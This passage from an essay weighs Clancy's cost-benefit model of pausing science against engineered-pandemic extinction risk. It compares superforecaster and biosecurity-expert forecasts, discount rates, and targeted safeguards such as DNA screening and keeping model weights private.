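Extinction changes the calculation because it would also prevent every later life. The experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Clancy converts these figures into a risk for each year of the time of perils and asks how valuable the long-term future must be before a pause becomes worthwhile. He measures that value in years of the present welfare of everyone on Earth. These are the results from the realistic model:

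| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring the lost future | 68 | 48 |
| Risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | About 95 years |

The last row is easier to understand in days. On the experts' forecasts, the net benefit of a year of science equals about eight days of everyone's present welfare. A 0.023% chance of losing a future worth 95 years of that welfare is also an expected loss of about eight days. So if the experts are right, anyone who expects civilisation to last several more centuries, and values those centuries nearly as much as the present, should prefer the pause.

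The case for a pause is weaker for people who give less weight to later generations. On the experts' forecasts, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who discounts future welfare by less than 1.4% a year. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the rate has to be below about 0.05%. American government guidance from 2023 recommended a rate of 1.1% for effects in the very distant future. At that rate, a pause would be worthwhile only if the experts are right.

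The experts' figures come from only 14 people, and extinction accounts for more than half of the added deaths they imply. The case for slowing all science therefore depends heavily on whether their 1% estimate for extinction is too high.

### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, partly because participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower risks. Among the experts, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32%. He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the third least worried put it at 0.01%. Finally, in an earlier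 study, experts' forecasts of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022 added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, but apparently only one took place.

The second reason is the most persuasive, because worrying about AI is no reason to think an asteroid strike is more likely. The first is weaker, since somebody can understand colleagues' opinions without understanding pandemics. The record of attacks is weak evidence either way, because even if the middle forecast of 2.75 attacks was correct, there was about a one in four chance of seeing no more than one.

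Newer evidence also favours superforecasters, but only slightly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial that gave some laboratory novices help from AI. About 5% of the novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% for the AI group, and the median virologist 40%. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

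Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The median answer was after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025. The tournament took place even earlier, so its participants had seen less of what AI can do.

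Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction against results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls this an unsolved problem and notes that groups of experts disagree so much that even the starting estimates are uncertain. Clancy's guess that the superforecasters have a 75% chance of being right is defensible, but it leaves a 25% chance that the danger is more than a hundred times greater.

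### Growing out of danger

Faster science may start the time of perils earlier and still reduce the total danger, if it also ends that period sooner. Clancy takes this idea from economic models by Chad Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which inventors can work on ordinary products or on safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their happiness, but they still want to stay alive, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Jones found that health's share of both research and total spending had risen, which fits the prediction.

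The two models differ on whether growth is dangerous. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for researchers but does no harm by itself. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy faces more risk each year, but growth also lets people afford to make themselves much safer sooner. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year for 50 years, or 4.9% in total. If faster growth raises the annual risk to 0.12% but shortens the period to 35 years, the total falls to 4.1%. If it shortens the period only to 45 years, the total rises to 5.3%.

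There is some evidence that science responds to new dangers. American spending on infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, roughly one in 20 new scientific papers was about covid. The tournament's experts also expected the danger to decline. Assuming that society does not change completely first, their forecasts imply a yearly risk of an engineered pandemic of 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13% after that.

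But the response to covid came after the pandemic had started, which would be too late if the first engineered virus were bad enough. The improvement would also have to be large. Clancy calculates that if better research brings the time of perils forward by a year, it must permanently cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to make up for it. A typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

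Whether delay helps also depends on how the danger builds up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes risks that accumulate for as long as people remain vulnerable, such as asteroid impacts, from risks that come with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. McAleese guesses that each year of preparation would reduce the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point and add only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. Waiting looks less attractive once other technologies are included, because a safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered viruses. These are rough personal estimates, but they show why someone can reasonably want slower AI and faster vaccine research.

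It may also be too late for a pause in biology. If scientists have already published the discoveries that an attacker needs, and only better AI is missing, stopping basic research would lose its benefits without delaying the danger. Clancy thinks there is a 50% chance of this, even if the experts are right about the size of the danger. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science could reduce the risk of extinction. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the danger.

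He declines to weigh that 6% against the value of the future because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. By his own figures, the possible loss would outweigh the benefits of science if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, and many people would accept that it is. But this calculation omits the equally likely case in which faster science reduces the danger, and the gain in that case could cancel the loss. The model therefore gives little support to slowing science, but doesn't rule it out.

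### Safeguards or a pause

Even if the experts are right, slowing all science makes sense only if no measure with smaller downsides would reduce the same danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams and colleagues also asked their participants how well two safeguards would work. One was compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers in the major economies. The other required developers to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their refusals. The median expert put the chance of people causing an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if both safeguards were also in place.

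By the experts' estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But these safeguards don't yet fully exist, since most leading Chinese models are open and the American screening rules don't cover private buyers. The safeguards would also be less effective against a government or a skilled group that can make its own DNA.

The survey asked about much smaller epidemics than the tournament did, so its results don't fit directly into Clancy's model, but they allow a rough comparison between safeguards and a pause. On the tournament experts' forecasts, a one-year pause would spare each person one year of added risk, or 0.0385%. If safeguards cut that risk by two-thirds, as they cut the total risk in the survey, they would lower each person's risk by about 0.026 percentage points every year, and their total benefit would exceed that of the pause in the second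 year. If they were only a tenth as effective, this would take about 15 years.

Targeted measures such as DNA screening would also cost far less than a pause on all science. The world spent about $357 billion on basic research in 2019, by Clancy's estimate, and nearly all of it had nothing to do with making viruses more dangerous. A pause would stop all of that research, whereas screening adds a small amount to the price of DNA. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed that it is valuable to combine several such measures, including model safeguards, access controls and DNA screening, even though nobody can yet measure well how much AI helps with biology.

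Clancy similarly concludes that policymakers should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, much as a government can cut taxes to promote growth while subsidising renewable energy. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research. If the higher estimates of accidents in influenza laboratories are right, stopping gain-of-function research on influenza could be worthwhile, even though stopping all science is not.

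The pause in the model is also worldwide. If the United States alone paused, scientists elsewhere might make the dangerous discovery almost as soon as it would have been made without a pause.

The remaining argument for a general slowdown is that it would delay dangers nobody has thought to screen for. But it would also slow the development of vaccines and ways of detecting new diseases.
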